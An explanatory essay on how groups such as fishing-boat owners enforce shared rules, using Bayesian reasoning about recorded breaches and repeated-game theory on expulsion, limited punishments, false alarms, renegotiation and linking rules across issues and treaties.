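Suppose that 10 percent of members are exploiters, who breach a rule in half of all seasons. The rest are honest, but each is recorded for a breach in 2 percent of seasons because either she or the warden made a mistake. In a group of 100 members, an average of 5 exploiters and 1.8 honest members would be recorded each season. A member with one recorded breach would therefore have about a 74 percent chance of being an exploiter.

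If honest members err in 10 percent of seasons, five exploiters and nine honest members among the same hundred will have a breach recorded, so the probability that a member with one recorded breach is an exploiter is only about 36 percent. A second breach in the following season raises it to 74 percent. An exploiter is 25 times as likely as an honest member to breach when honest members err 2 percent of the time, but only 5 times as likely when they err 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each breach multiplies the odds that a member is an exploiter by that ratio, so two breaches at the higher error rate are as strong evidence as one at the lower rate.

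Clean seasons are also evidence about a member, because exploiters have fewer of them. The table gives the probability that a member with a given record is an exploiter.

| Record | Honest members err 2% of the time | Honest members err 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% |
| One breach in the first season | 74% | 36% |
| Breaches in the first two seasons | 99% | 74% |
| One breach, then five clean seasons | 9% | 3% |
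| Ten clean seasons, then one breach | 0.3% | 0.2% |

No single number of breaches is right for every rule. The owners could reasonably take one night of fishing in the closed season more seriously than two late weighings, since honest people are often late but rarely fish in the closed season by accident. They should also treat a newcomer's breach differently from one by a member who has complied for ten years. If they chose their members carefully enough that only 1 percent are exploiters, one breach at the 2 percent error rate raises the probability that the member is an exploiter to just 20 percent.

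The long-standing member's low figure depends on exploiters cheating often. Vanderschraaf's successful Fooles cheated only some of the time, and an exploiter who poaches in one season out of ten can easily build up a good record. If exploiters behave that way and the error rate is 2 percent, a member who commits one breach after ten clean seasons has about a 19 percent probability of being an exploiter, instead of 0.3 percent.

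Poor detection can weaken the evidence further. Suppose the exploiters again breach in half of all seasons, but the warden catches only one breach in ten and still wrongly records honest members 2 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, a member with a single recorded breach has only about a 22 percent chance of being an exploiter. The owners are therefore more likely to have caught an honest neighbour than someone who had got away with many other breaches.

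Even if there is a 74 percent chance that the member is an exploiter, there is still about one chance in four that she is honest. Whether the owners should expel her depends on how much they would lose by expelling an honest member and by keeping an exploiter. They would need less certainty to fine her or inspect her boat more closely for a season, and inspection would also give them better evidence.

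### Intent, concealment and repair

The owners usually know more than the fact that a breach occurred. If the poacher acted on purpose, they can rule out the misread calendar, but they still need to know why she did it, because only some reasons recur. An owner who went out because her engine had failed and she was a week from bankruptcy may never be in that position again. One who tells the meeting that a night's catch was worth the risk has given them the Foole's reason, which will still apply next year.

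Trying to hide a breach can be stronger evidence that a member is an exploiter than the breach itself. Suppose exploiters try to hide 80 percent of their breaches and honest members 10 percent of theirs. At the 10 percent error rate, a breach that the member tried to hide raises the probability that the member is an exploiter from 36 percent to about 82 percent, while one that the member made no attempt to hide lowers it to about 11 percent. As with Krasner's spies, hiding a breach may damage a rule less than defying it openly, yet reflect worse on the member.

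In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) describes a community that acts on this difference. Its members can use a magic ring, like the one in Plato's *Republic*, to cheat while looking like somebody else. The community forgives open cheats once they have cooperated again, but it never forgives anyone it catches cheating with the ring. One reason is that ring users cause the others to punish innocent people. Vanderschraaf finds that this rule can deter even a well-hidden cheat if members value the future enough and the ring is likely enough to fail.

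Expelling members for any single recorded breach would weaken this evidence, because an honest owner who had misread the calendar would have a strong reason to hide her catch. Suppose fear leads honest members to hide half of their slips instead of a tenth. A hidden breach then raises the probability that a member is dishonest from 36 percent to only about 47 percent, and the owners can no longer reliably tell frightened members from dishonest ones.

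Repair is informative when an exploiter would lose too much by imitating it. Anyone can apologise, but an owner who reports herself before the warden finds out, hands over the catch and agrees to carry a tracker has given up both what she gained and her chance to repeat the breach. Hobbes's demand that a repentant offender give security for the future makes sense for the same reason.

Later compliance can also lower the probability that the member is an exploiter. Vanderschraaf discusses a strategy of Robert Sugden's in which an offender regains her innocence by performing a set number of times. The example above suggests requiring five clean seasons at the 2 percent error rate and three at the 10 percent rate, since that is how long it takes to bring the probability back below the original 10 percent. An exploiter who knows the number may behave until the period ends, so the owners would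 do well to keep giving the earlier breach some weight.

### When people judge their own lapses

People also draw conclusions from their own breaches. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), argued that willpower works much like a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's present and future selves. At noon a drinker prefers a sober evening, but by nine, with a drink in reach, she prefers to drink. She can resist by adopting a personal rule that makes tonight a test case for every later night. If she drinks now, she will expect to drink tomorrow too, so she has much more at stake than one evening.

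For someone who has made a rule not to drink, part of her reason to abstain tonight is her confidence that she will also abstain later. A lapse is dangerous because it lowers that confidence, which gives her some reason to treat every lapse as serious. But if she takes one drink as proof that she can't keep the rule, she loses her reason to refuse the second.

In *Relapse Prevention* (1985), the psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon described the abstinence violation effect, in which someone who has sworn off alcohol has one drink, blames a permanent flaw in herself, and keeps drinking because she thinks she has already failed. In a 1987 study of people giving up smoking, Curry, Marlatt and Gordon found that those who relapsed after a first cigarette had blamed it more on lasting, general faults in themselves than those who recovered. That fits the theory, although heavier smokers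 might both blame themselves more and find it harder to stop.

Studies of dieting disagree about whether one lapse leads to another. Herman and Mack (1975) gave students milkshakes and then asked them to taste ice cream. Those who normally restrained their eating ate more ice cream after a milkshake than without one, as if the day's diet were already lost. But Tomiyama and colleagues (2009) tracked dieters in everyday life and found that they did not overeat after breaking their diets. The effect seems real for some people in some settings, but it does not hold for lapses in general.

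Robson argues that people feel the most guilt over their first broken covenants and gradually become desensitised, which leads them to break more. If so, leniency also carries a risk, because ignoring the poacher's first offence might make a second more likely.

Unlike the drinker, who has to go on living with herself, the owners can expel a neighbour who breaks the agreement. Companies also don't have cravings. But if the owners treat one night's fishing as proof that their neighbour is a poacher, she has less reason to stay in harbour the next night, since she has already lost the good name she would be protecting. If she goes out again, they may take it as confirmation, although their verdict helped cause it. They could avoid this by telling her at the first breach what she has to do to regain their trust and how long it will take.

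## When does the threat of permanent expulsion sustain cooperation?

Even if one night's poaching reveals little about the neighbour who did it, the owners might still want a rule that expels her for good. If everyone knows about this threat, perhaps nobody will poach.

The first case has two players, owners who share a bay, so expelling one ends cooperation. As before, each owner gets 3 per period if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0.

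### If every breach comes to light

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that under grim trigger, the offender also stops cooperating for good, since she would only lose by cooperating with someone who has stopped.

Write δ for the discount factor. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) to each owner. An owner who cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). She does at least as well by cooperating if

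3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A chapter on environmental agreements from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives a general rule for when the threat sustains cooperation. The discount factor must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the payoff from cheating and the payoff after cooperation ends.

No other threat can bring the threshold below 0.5. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, introduced the optimal penal code, which punishes any deviation with the worst credible outcome for the player who deviated. A punishment is credible if no single player would gain by backing out of it alone. If the harshest credible threat cannot sustain an agreement, no milder threat can. Grim trigger is the harshest credible threat in the owners' game because an owner can always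 get at least 1 per period by cheating, so no punishment can leave her with less, and grim trigger leaves her with exactly 1.

But patient owners don't need the harshest threat. At a discount factor of 0.9, an owner who cheats gains 2. Under permanent punishment, she loses 2 in every later period, which is worth 18 today. Under a two-period suspension, in which both owners cheat for two periods and then cooperate again, she loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42, which is still more than she gained. A one-period suspension fails because she loses only 1.8.

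Under Abreu's codes, the punishment depends on who broke the agreement and not on what she did, which seems to permit expulsion for minor breaches. Mailath, Nocke and White (2015), in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, show that this simplification can fail when others can respond before the period ends. In their example, one deviation gains the offender 6, and the worst available treatment later reduces her payoff by only 4. A second player can cut the gain to 1 by retaliating immediately, but this lowers the retaliator's own payoff by 1, so she needs a later reward. The two players' later payoffs rise and fall together, so rewarding the retaliator also means treating the offender less harshly. After a different deviation, where nobody can retaliate immediately, only the harshest later treatment is enough to deter the offender. The right punishment therefore depends on the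 breach, even though every player is purely calculating.

### If some breaches go unseen

The argument for severity is much stronger when cheating may go undetected. Suppose catches vary so much that an owner cannot tell from a poor catch whether her neighbour cheated, and the payoffs are averages. Both owners rely on the warden, who detects only some breaches.

The expected loss from cheating is now the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Permanent punishment means a loss of 18, so it deters cheating if the warden catches at least 2/18 of breaches, or about 11 percent. The two-period suspension means a loss of 3.42, so it deters cheating only if he catches at least about 58 percent. If he catches a share between those two figures, only permanent punishment deters cheating.

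The main theoretical case for expelling members after a single breach is that, if members can hide most of what they do, a regime has to severely punish the few breaches it detects. But a longer suspension also helps. A five-period suspension would deter breaches at a detection rate of 27 percent, and a ten-period suspension would do so at 17 percent.

Even permanent punishment can be too weak to deter a breach. The warden in an earlier example caught one breach in ten, so the expected loss from permanent punishment is 1.8, which is less than the gain of 2. The owners have no harsher credible threat, so they would have to hire a second warden or make poaching less profitable.

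### If honest members can look guilty

So far the threat has done no harm, because it deters breaches and no one has to be expelled. With false alarms, owners can be expelled even when they complied. Suppose that in each period there is a 5 percent chance that the record shows a breach although both owners complied, and that the warden catches 90 percent of real breaches.

Let V be the value of the arrangement to each owner while cooperation lasts. Under grim trigger, she gets 3 now. Next period, cooperation continues with probability 0.95. Otherwise it ends for good, leaving her with 1 per period forever, which is worth 10:

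V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95 × V + 0.05 × 10), so V ≈ 23.8.

Under the two-period suspension, a false alarm costs two bad periods, and then cooperation resumes:

V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95 × V + 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × V)), so V ≈ 28.4.

Without errors, V would be 30. Grim trigger lowers it by 6.2 points and the suspension lowers it by 1.6, although neither owner ever cheats. The suspension still deters cheating because a breach raises the chance of punishment from 5 to 90 percent, and the expected loss of about 2.7 exceeds the gain of 2.

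The table compares penalties of different lengths, all at a discount factor of 0.9.

| Length of penalty | Lowest detection rate that deters, with no false alarms | Value of cooperation with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | never deters | 29.1, if members complied anyway |
| 2 periods | 58% | 28.4 |
| 5 periods | 27% | 26.9 |
| 10 periods | 17% | 25.5 |
| Permanent | 11% | 23.8 |

Grim trigger does badly here because it punishes far more than deterrence requires, not because the punishment is permanent. Suppose the owners held a random draw after each recorded breach, ending cooperation permanently 14 percent of the time and ignoring the breach otherwise. That would be just enough to deter breaches, and cooperation would be worth 28.8, slightly more than under the two-period suspension. The rule would be hard to defend to an honest owner who lost her bay in the draw, but it shows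 that rare severe penalties and frequent mild ones can reduce the value of cooperation by about the same amount on average.

Owners can also require stronger evidence before they punish. Suppose a camera on the headland catches only 30 percent of real breaches but wrongly implicates an honest pair in just 0.1 percent of periods. If the owners ignore the warden's record and impose a five-period suspension on camera evidence alone, they still deter cheating, and cooperation is worth 29.9. In a 1992 passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce made the general point that acting on weaker evidence with a milder punishment usually wastes value, because weaker evidence separates good behaviour from bad less well. So a regime may have good reason to punish severely if it does so only when it is nearly certain of a breach.

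A rule that expels for any breach does the opposite, and the effect worsens as the package of rules grows. Suppose a regime has 20 rules, and an honest member accidentally breaks each of them in 1 percent of periods, independently. Her chance of getting through a period without a breach is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. If any breach expels her, she lasts about 5.5 periods on average. With four rules, like those on the lake, she would last about 25.

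Expelling only members who break two rules in the same period would extend her average stay to about 59 periods. But it would also let a member deliberately break one rule every period without consequence, so the regime would need some smaller penalty for single breaches.

### Punishments that end

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a group can keep cooperating indefinitely despite false alarms. Their group is a cartel whose members agree to produce less than they would in competition to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price might mean that somebody cheated or that customers bought less that week.

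The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce at the higher competitive level for a fixed time, then cut back again. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the two effects exactly balance.

In this model no firm ever cheats, and the firms know it. When the price collapses, they know that weak demand caused it, but they fight a price war anyway. They would prefer to skip it, but then no firm would gain from restraint in normal times. The price wars therefore sustain the cartel, even though they look like its breakdown. Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. Those numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s.

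The cartel punishes everybody because its firms cannot tell who, if anyone, cheated, and have no way to punish a suspect alone. The owners on the lake are usually better able to identify a cheater and punish only that owner. They could still copy another feature of the model, in which the firms may settle for somewhat less than the full monopoly profit. A slightly looser agreement gives each firm less to gain by cheating, so the price wars can be rarer or shorter. Similarly, owners with an unreliable warden might prefer a slightly less strict catch limit.

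Tit-for-tat uses an even shorter punishment. A player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If both players use it and one cheats by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns cheating indefinitely. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, notes that both players would do better to abandon the strategy at that point, so the threat to keep following it is not credible in the game-theoretic sense.

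Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by forgiving some breaches. In *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated evolving populations in which ordinary tit-for-tat first drove out the cheats and a more forgiving version then took over. But with the owners' payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, cheating a player becomes profitable if she forgives more than about 26 percent of breaches. If she and her partner each forgive a quarter, one slip leads to three retaliations on average before cooperation resumes.

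Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who has cheated by mistake ends the cycle by accepting one round of retaliation without hitting back, and both players then cooperate again. Barrett describes a similar strategy called Getting-Even, in which a player cooperates unless she has cheated less often than somebody else. If one player cheats for 20 periods, the other may cheat for 20 periods in return, whereas a tit-for-tat player would stop retaliating once the offender cooperated again.

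Contrition works when the offender knows that she slipped. If the warden wrongly records a breach, the accused owner sees no reason to be contrite, so she treats her neighbour's retaliation as a new offence and the cycle starts again. Members who want to rely on contrition therefore need a single record that they all accept, even when they think it is wrong. The owners' yearly meeting could settle disputes about the record.

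### From pairs to communities

In a larger group, members may rarely deal with the same person twice, so someone who is cheated cannot count on retaliating later. Theorists have often relied on the threat of contagion to sustain cooperation in such groups. Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too, and cooperation eventually collapses everywhere. This strategy applies grim trigger to a whole community, and a single mistake can start the collapse.

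Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2023), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, measured how much worse mistakes are for a community than for a pair. In their model, a dealing can fail even if both sides are honest, and it always fails if either cheats. Members can see how often a new partner's past dealings failed, but not whose fault it was. The best strategies are tolerant ones, in which a failure only sometimes turns a member into a permanent defector, much like the owners' dice. (The authors assume that two partners never settle for cheating each other if both could do better by cooperating.)

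Their formulas give the largest share of the gain from cooperating that patient members can keep. In the last column, members can refuse a dealing without it counting as a failure.

| Payoff from cheating a cooperator | Honest dealings that fail | Fixed pair | Community | Community that can refuse dealings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 5% | 99% | 96% | 97% |
| 3.5 | 20% | 94% | 82% | 88% |
| 3.5 | 40% | 83% | 0% | 69% |
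| 5 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 90% |

At the owners' usual payoffs, shown in the bottom row, a community whose members cannot refuse to deal with one another cannot sustain any cooperation if there is even slight noise. Members cheat anyone with a bad record, those dealings fail, and the failures count against people who did nothing wrong. If members can decline to deal with someone, her record no longer damages theirs. So excluding a person can protect a community very well, provided that those who exclude her don't look guilty for it. Vanderschraaf's boycotts worked for a similar reason.

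Contagion also depends on every member being calculating. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) added a few members who follow a fixed habit even when it is against their interest, and found that contagious strategies then fail to sustain cooperation. They assume that each member sees a small sample of a new partner's past actions. Cooperation can then survive only if members gain more by cheating against a cheat than against a cooperator. In those games, the strategies that sustain it are essentially unique. Members cooperate with a partner who has no observed breaches, punish a single observed breach only some of the time, and cheat a partner who has two or more.

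The owners' game is of the other kind, since cheating gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a cheat. In such a game, always cheating is the only stable outcome if members see only actions. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation can be sustained in every prisoner's dilemma if members see only what a partner did to people who were cooperating. This record leaves out defensive violations, which can make an honest owner look like a cheat.

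Camera and Gioffré (2024), in *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships*, studied partnerships that last several periods before everyone changes partner. They limit the spread of cheating to part of each partnership. For example, if someone cheats in the second period, those affected cheat in the second period of later partnerships and cooperate in the other periods. This threat deters less than grim trigger, but members are more willing to carry it out because they have less to lose. It works better than grim trigger when members are patient and being cheated causes large losses.

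Many groups avoid contagion by paying someone to enforce the rules. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky compared the two approaches and found that, if the enforcers are effective enough, groups sustain the most cooperation when the enforcers punish an offender once, as hard as they can, and everyone then goes straight back to cooperating with her.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that adding a boycott to the enforcers' punishment can weaken their incentive to punish. Punishing is a burden to enforcers, who take it on only because they benefit from the community's future cooperation. On the lake, the warden might live on a levy on the catch. If each breach he reported also shut down part of the fishery, his pay would fall and he would have less reason to report the next one. The warden himself needs to face a stronger threat. In the model, all cooperation stops if the enforcers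 fail to punish.

Enforcers also make an accidental collapse much less likely. If members and enforcers each independently make a mistake 1 percent of the time, a contagious community faces a collapse after one dealing in a hundred. With enforcers, a collapse takes two simultaneous mistakes, which happens in one dealing in ten thousand. Where the enforcers are weak, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the group should add a milder community response, such as requiring the offender to contribute extra in the next period or excluding her from the benefits. They also cite research, including Ali and Miller's, that found permanent exclusion discourages people from reporting past breaches.

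### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Suppose one of the two owners in the bay has cheated, and grim trigger now requires both to cheat forever. The threat passes the usual test of credibility because neither owner would gain by returning to cooperation alone. But the offender can suggest that they forget the breach and both cooperate again, which would give each of them 3 per period instead of 1.

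Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk to each other will probably accept an offer to resume cooperation after a breach. If they believed cooperation was possible before the breach, they have no reason to think it impossible now. But if players always forgave breaches, no one would fear punishment for cheating, and they could not sustain cooperation in the first place.

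The proposed solution is a punishment that the victim wants to carry out. The offender keeps cooperating for a while as the victim cheats, and then both go back to cooperating. With the owners' payoffs, the offender gets 0 and the victim gets 5 during the punishment. The victim would refuse to skip it, because she would then get only 3. On the lake, the offender might hand her catch quota to the neighbour for a period.

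At a discount factor of 0.9, one period of this penalty is enough to deter a breach. The offender loses 3 next period, which is worth 2.7 today and exceeds her gain of 2. She also does better by accepting the penalty than by resisting it. Accepting it and then cooperating is worth 27 to her, while refusing for a period and then facing the same penalty again is worth 25.3. The pair lose 1 point in total, compared with 8 under the two-period suspension.

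The method can also be severe. The owners could extend the penalty to ten periods before the offender would prefer to leave. Over ten periods she would lose 17.6 in present value, almost as much as the 18 she would lose under grim trigger, so the penalty would deter breaches even if the warden caught only 12 percent of them. Poor detection can therefore justify a severe penalty, but that penalty need not be permanent expulsion, which would leave the offender no way to make amends.

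The owners must know who cheated, which Green and Porter's firms did not. A false alarm would hurt an innocent owner badly, though her neighbour would gain some of what she lost. That gain gives the neighbour a motive to accuse her falsely, so the alleged victim should not keep the record.

Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a faulty step in one of Farrell and Maskin's general proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The direct check of the owners' case above does not rely on the general theorem. A later paper, *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, models the talks that may follow a breach by treating a proposal to change the plan as a move in the game. One player may get the chance to make such a proposal at the end of each period, and the others can respond to the proposal itself, much as a community might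 punish someone for offering a bribe.

### When expulsion sets the offender free

In a regime with more than two members, the victims' willingness to punish a breach depends on how much they lose by punishing. Barrett illustrates this with a model of environmental treaties. In one example, a country that cuts pollution gives up 4 points, and every country, itself included, gains 3. A country that pollutes gives up nothing and still gains 3 points for each country that cuts.

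Suppose a country cheats and then offers to make amends by cutting pollution while the others pollute. With two countries, the victim gets a payoff of 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving at once, so it punishes. With three, each of the two victims gets 3 by punishing and 5 by forgiving. With ten, each victim gets 3 by punishing and 26 by forgiving. Members can punish a cheater only by stopping their own pollution cuts, and the more members there are, the more they hurt themselves by doing so.

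Barrett finds that large groups can sustain full cooperation in this way only when they gain little from it. If each country's cuts cost it 149 points and bring every country 1 point, up to 150 countries can cooperate fully, but each then gains only 1 point compared with having no treaty. The FAO chapter similarly concludes that when many countries share a resource, each is responsible for only a small part of the problem, so the others can credibly threaten only a small punishment.

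The ten countries might try to avoid hurting themselves by expelling the offender and carrying on without it. In Barrett's example, this rewards the offender. As a member in good standing it got 26 points per period, and as an outsider it gets 27, because it benefits from the other nine countries' cuts and makes none of its own. The other nine drop from 26 to 23 each. Barrett observes that the worst a member can do to the others by breaking a treaty is to act as it would if it had left. Expulsion lets it act that way every period without breaking the treaty.

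An expelled owner who can still fish is in the same position, unless the other nine can deny her something she values more than the extra catch, such as access to the only buyer in town. Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade between members and non-members. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable way to penalize countries for staying outside.

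## Should breaking one rule cost a member the benefits of all the others?

The Montreal Protocol puts a country's trade at risk to protect the ozone layer. A regime can link its own rules in a similar way, so that a member that breaks one loses benefits it gets from the others. Expulsion for a single breach is the extreme form of this, because breaking any rule then means losing every benefit of membership.

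The case for linking the rules depends on some being harder to keep than others. Some are so easy to keep that the threat of losing their benefits is stronger than it needs to be. Others are so tempting to break that a member would do so even if it meant losing all of that rule's benefits.

### Spare deterrence

Suppose the two owners who share a bay have a discount factor of 0.6 and two rules. Rule A sets the mesh size of their nets, and rule B sets a closed season. If both owners keep a rule, each is 2 points a season better off than if neither does. Future cooperation under each rule is therefore worth 2 × (0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 3 points today. An owner immediately gains 1 point by breaking rule A and 4 points by breaking rule B.

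| | Gain from a breach | Future cooperation lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A alone | 1 | 3 | A holds |
| Rule B alone | 4 | 3 | B fails |
| A and B linked | 5 | 6 | Both hold |

If each rule is enforced separately, the owners use legal nets but fish all year. If they agree that any breach ends cooperation under both rules, an owner who is going to break one may as well break both. Even then she loses more than she gains, because rule A's surplus of 2 points of deterrence more than covers rule B's shortfall of 1.

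Linking the rules still works only if the owners are patient enough. If the rules are enforced separately, rule A holds at a discount factor of 0.33 or more and rule B at 0.67 or more. If they are linked, both hold at about 0.56 or more. At 0.5, linking would do harm, because the owners would break both rules when they could have kept rule A on its own.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, analysed this effect among firms that compete with one another in several markets. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives a simple example. Two firms can keep prices high in one market if their discount factor is at least 0.5. In a second market, where each period lasts twice as long, they need at least 0.71. If a price cut in either market starts a price war in both, 0.62 is enough to keep prices high in both.

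Bernheim and Whinston also found that linking identical markets achieves nothing, which they called an irrelevance result. An owner would gain 2 by breaking two rules like A and 8 by breaking two like B, and would lose 6 in either case. She would keep the first pair and break the second, whether or not the rules were linked. A regime therefore can't make its rules easier to enforce just by adding more of the same kind.

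Li and Powell (2018), in *Multilateral Interactions Improve Cooperation Under Random Fluctuations*, found an exception. Suppose there are two rules, and an owner would gain 4 by breaking either one in one season out of four and 1 in the others, with the gains varying independently. If the rules are enforced separately, each has to lapse whenever the gain from breaking it is 4, so it holds in 75 percent of seasons. If the owners link the rules, they can keep both when only one gain is 4, since the total gain of 5 is less than the loss of about 5.8 from losing the benefits of both rules. They need to waive one rule only when both gains are 4, which happens in one season out of sixteen. Each rule then holds in about 97 percent of seasons.

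Li and Powell prove that with enough such rules, cooperation depends on the average temptation rather than the largest. Their result assumes that everybody can see how tempting each rule currently is to break, and that the temptations don't all peak together. A jump in the price of fish would increase the temptation to break every rule on the lake, so linking the rules would then help much less.

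Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory predicts. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* finds that US airlines with little multimarket contact do not cooperate in setting fares, while those that compete in many of the same markets coordinate almost perfectly.

Laboratory results are less favourable. In *Multigame Contact*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2024) had people play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas at once, either with one partner or with a different partner in each. The *Online Appendix to “Multigame Contact”* puts the minimum discount factor for cooperation at 0.11 in the easy game and 0.52 in the hard game, but linking the games makes cooperation in both possible at 0.38. At a discount factor of 0.5, having a single partner should therefore have made cooperation possible in the hard game. Yet sharing a partner did not raise cooperation overall.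 In an earlier version of the paper, Montez, Laferrière and colleagues reported that people often linked the games. This made them more likely to cooperate in both but less likely to cooperate in only one, so some pairs failed to cooperate in the easy game as well as the hard one.

### Mistakes under linked rules

Linking two rules makes false alarms more harmful, because a mistake about either rule ends cooperation under both. Thomas imagines two markets, each with a one in four chance of a slump that the firms can't tell apart from cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, they have a 6 in 16 chance of losing cooperation in just one and a 1 in 16 chance of losing it in both. If they link the markets, a slump in either ends cooperation in both, so the chance of losing both rises to 7 in 16.

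False alarms also weaken the threat, since a member has less to lose by breaking the rules of a regime that may soon collapse anyway. In the owners' example, rule A alone would survive if false alarms ended cooperation in up to 44 percent of seasons, but the linked pair fails once false alarms under the two rules combined would end cooperation in more than about 7 percent.

Linking can be harmful when countries see cheating that didn't happen but beneficial when they miss real cheating, according to a 2002 paper by Josh Ederington cited in *Does Limited Punishment Limit the Scope for Cross-Retaliation?* (Chisik and Onder, 2017). Like the threat of permanent expulsion, linking makes most sense for a regime that misses many breaches and rarely accuses the innocent.

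Thomas also describes a better way to link noisy markets, where firms respond more mildly to one bad signal and more harshly to two. Suppose there are two rules, and an owner gains 2 by breaking either one. The warden catches 90 percent of real breaches but, for each rule, wrongly records a breach by an honest owner in 20 percent of seasons. If the owners punish each recorded breach separately, they need a penalty of about 2.9 per breach to deter cheating, and an honest owner loses about 1.1 a season on average.

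They could instead ignore a recorded breach of only one rule and impose a penalty of about 14.3 when breaches of both rules are recorded in the same season. An honest owner has both recorded in 4 percent of seasons, so she loses only about 0.6 a season on average. Breaking one rule raises her chance of having both recorded to 18 percent, which is just enough to deter her.

This method fails if the warden is too accurate. With wrongful records in only 2 percent of seasons, an owner who breaks one rule can count on a clean record under the other, and the owners would need a penalty of about 114 to deter her. Thomas finds that linking markets doesn't raise profits when each has too little noise, for the same reason, since there is a limit to how harshly firms can punish one another. Linking a noisy market to one where every price cut is visible may also fail, because a firm that cheats only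 in the noisy market never produces the second bad signal needed to trigger the harsher punishment.

### When an offender has nothing left to lose

Linking also changes what a member does after deciding to break a rule. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that if the law executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, it gives someone who has committed the assault no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Both cases lack what economists call marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that discourages a further or worse offence. *Hanged for a Sheep* (Friedman and Sjostrom, 1993) takes its title from the saying that one might as well be hanged for a sheep as for a lamb.

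Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, reaches the same conclusion about governments. If a government knows that the others will abandon every linked agreement after any breach, it does best to break all of them at once if it breaks any.

Suppose the price of fish in the bay rises for a season, so that an offender now gains 7 by breaking the closed season. The owners have no threat that can prevent this. If the rules are enforced separately, she still has a reason to use legal nets, but if enforcement is linked, she breaks both rules, gaining 8 and losing 6. Delay makes this worse, because if the warden catches her in May and the owners meet in December, she gains nothing by keeping the mesh rule for those seven months.

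Stigler adds that convicting innocent people encourages crime, since it narrows the difference between what the guilty and the innocent can expect. Similarly, in a linked regime with a careless warden, an owner who expects to be wrongly recorded as breaking one rule has less reason to keep any of the others.

The owners can avoid much of this by linking the rules only partly. Suppose a breach of rule B ends cooperation under B for good but suspends cooperation under A for just one season. The offender loses 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in today's terms from the suspension and 4.2 in total, which is more than the usual gain of 4. If she breaks rule A too, she gains 1 more but loses the rest of A's future benefits, worth 1.8, so she has a reason to keep rule A even in a season when she can't resist breaking B.

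### Linking issues in trade agreements

Governments face the same choice when they decide whether to use tariffs to enforce, say, an environmental agreement. Trade economists call this issue linkage. In *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001), two countries face a separate prisoner's dilemma on each of several issues. A single grand agreement is usually best in this model, because governments can use spare deterrence from one issue to enforce cooperation on another. Rules against linking, like those of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), only take away options. Giovanni Maggi argued in 1999 that trade diversion makes punishments under multilateral trade agreements relatively stronger, and Spagnolo extends this argument to other issues.

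In Spagnolo's model, governments see everything the others do, so there are no false alarms. A government may gain more by breaking two agreements at once than the total it would gain by breaking each separately. It might then do better to give each issue to an independent agency, such as a central bank, so that it can't easily break both at once. Even without false alarms, linking the issues can reduce cooperation if it rules out that arrangement and neither issue has much deterrence to spare for the other.

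Limão asks whether linking two agreements strengthens both or strengthens one and weakens the other. If the issues are unrelated, such as car tariffs and whaling, linking only shifts deterrence from one agreement to the other. Governments that can't fully enforce either agreement may get stricter environmental standards but have to accept higher tariffs. Limão cites a 1992 experiment by Phillips and Mason in which linking two markets raised cooperation in one and lowered it in the other. People who lose from this exchange may well block it. On the lake, owners who gain most from the mesh rule would object if the others loosened it to make the closed season easier to enforce.

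Linking two agreements can strengthen both if a member would gain less from breaking them together than the total it would gain from breaking each alone. For example, a boat owner who uses illegal nets and also fishes in the closed season can still fill her boat only once a night. Limão finds that this condition can hold for tariffs and environmental taxes, but only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and the industries that compete with imports are not too powerful.

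Chisik and Onder defend restrictions on where a country can retaliate, although Spagnolo's model gives a reason to oppose them. Under WTO rules, an injured country should retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred, unless that would be impractical or ineffective. By 2017, countries had asked nine times to retaliate under a different agreement, and the WTO had authorised it three times, for Ecuador, Antigua and Barbuda, and Brazil.

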